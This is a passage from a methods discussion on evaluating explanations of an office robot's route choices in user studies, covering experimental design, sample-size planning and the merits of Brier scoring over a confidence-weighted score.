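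The intensive-care design leaves the numbers of decisions and prediction questions open, giving them as "X" and "Y". The design for medical images recommends 20 images, with the AI wrong on three, because more mistakes could quickly destroy people's trust. But with three mistakes, each person's hit rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to measure an individual's performance well.

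### A study of the office robot

Suppose that researchers want to know whether an explanation helps supervisors approve good routes and reject bad ones. The robot still counts each second as one unit and each private office as 15. A study could combine the proposals like this:

1. Assign people at random to two groups. Both groups watch the robot choose between a short and a long corridor on ten practice maps. The explanation group reads the costs behind each choice. The other group reads only a description, such as "I took the long corridor", so that both groups have something to read.
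2. Ask everyone to rate how well they understand the robot.
3. Show 20 new maps without explanations, and have people predict the route.
4. Show another 20 maps with a proposed route on each. Ask whether the robot would take this route if it were working properly, and how likely the person's answer is to be right, from 50% to 100%.
5. Repeat the rating, then ask people to explain in their own words how the robot chooses.

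The short corridor should always pass more private offices than the long one, and the robot should take each corridor on ten of the prediction maps. People who think the robot only minimises time will always predict the short corridor, and people who think it avoids offices at any cost will always predict the long one, so both groups will get ten right. Only people with some idea of how the robot weighs time against privacy can expect to do better than guessing.

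Ten of the 20 proposed routes should be sound and ten faulty, with each corridor appearing equally often in both sets. To create a faulty plan, the researchers replace the robot's route with the less efficient one. People can't detect these faults from general knowledge of buildings, because both corridors lead to the desk.

The main outcome is the difference between the groups in the share of these 20 judgements they get right. Researchers should choose this outcome before they collect data. If they measured five unrelated outcomes and the explanation had no effect, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one difference looked significant at the usual 5% level.

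Overall accuracy is a fair main outcome here because half the plans are sound and half are faulty, so one more false alarm (rejecting a sound plan) cancels out one more hit (catching a faulty one). The researchers should still report hits and false alarms separately.

Asking more questions also reduces the number of people the study needs. Assume that people get about 70% right and that answers to different questions have an average correlation of 0.1. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, the study would need:

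| Questions per person | Reliability of the test | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | about 144 |
| 10 | 0.53 | about 84 |
| 20 | 0.69 | about 64 |
| 40 | 0.82 | about 54 |

Asking 20 questions instead of four reduces the number of participants needed across the two groups by 160. Increasing the number of questions to 40 reduces it by only about 20 more, and tired participants may answer carelessly.

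The researchers should report the ratings separately from the test scores, because an average of the two could show no change if the explanation raised ratings and lowered accuracy. The first rating measures how well people think they understand the robot before a test reveals any gaps. Comparing it with the second rating shows whether the test changed their minds.

This design can't show how closely supervisors would watch for faults on an ordinary day, because half the routes are faulty and people know they are taking a test. A follow-up in a real building could use the team measures from Gyevnar and Towers and record how often supervisors intervene when faults occur at their natural rate.

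### Joining accuracy and confidence in one score

The stated probabilities allow the researchers to calculate a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts. For one answer it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the person gave and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

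Ana and Ben are invented participants who each predicted ten routes. Their "sure" answers count as 90% confidence and their "unsure" answers as 60%. Ana was right on five of her eight sure answers and neither of her unsure ones, so her average squared error is (5 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.32. Ben was right on both of his sure answers and five of his eight unsure ones, so his is (2 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.19. Lower is better, and Ana would have scored 0.25 if she had said 50% every time.

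People get the best expected Brier score by being honest about their confidence. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is zero only when the stated probability equals the true chance. The second doesn't depend on what the person says.

Sukkerd and colleagues scored each answer from −4 to +4, using the person's confidence rating and making it negative if the answer was wrong. If *c* is the confidence rating and *q* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is *c*(2*q* − 1). Whenever *q* is above 50%, this is highest at *c* = 4, so a person who is barely better than guessing does best by reporting complete confidence.

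The two methods can therefore rank people in opposite orders. Suppose that two people are each right 60% of the time, and treat a rating of 0 as 50%, a rating of 4 as 100%, and the ratings between them as evenly spaced:

| | Always completely confident | Always slightly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 4 | 1 |
| Equivalent probability | 100% | 62.5% |
| Average score from −4 to +4 (higher is better) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
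| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The second person has a much more accurate view of their own ability, but only the Brier score rewards it.

This weakness hardly affects the conclusion of the delivery-robot experiment. Explanations raised the estimated score by 1.72 points and confidence by 0.42. On suitable routes, the extra confidence would have added only about 0.15 points if accuracy had stayed at 68% and people had been equally confident in right and wrong answers. Most of the gain must therefore have come from better judgements. The bias would matter more for an explanation that made people much more confident and barely more accurate, as in the trial with GPT-4.

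Studies that report a Brier score should also report accuracy, because people with different levels of understanding can get the same score. A person who guesses and always says 50% scores 0.25. A person who is right three times out of four and always claims to be certain also scores 0.25, because a quarter of their answers score 1 and the rest score 0. The guesser needs to learn how the robot works, while the other person already knows a fair amount and needs to learn when to be less certain.
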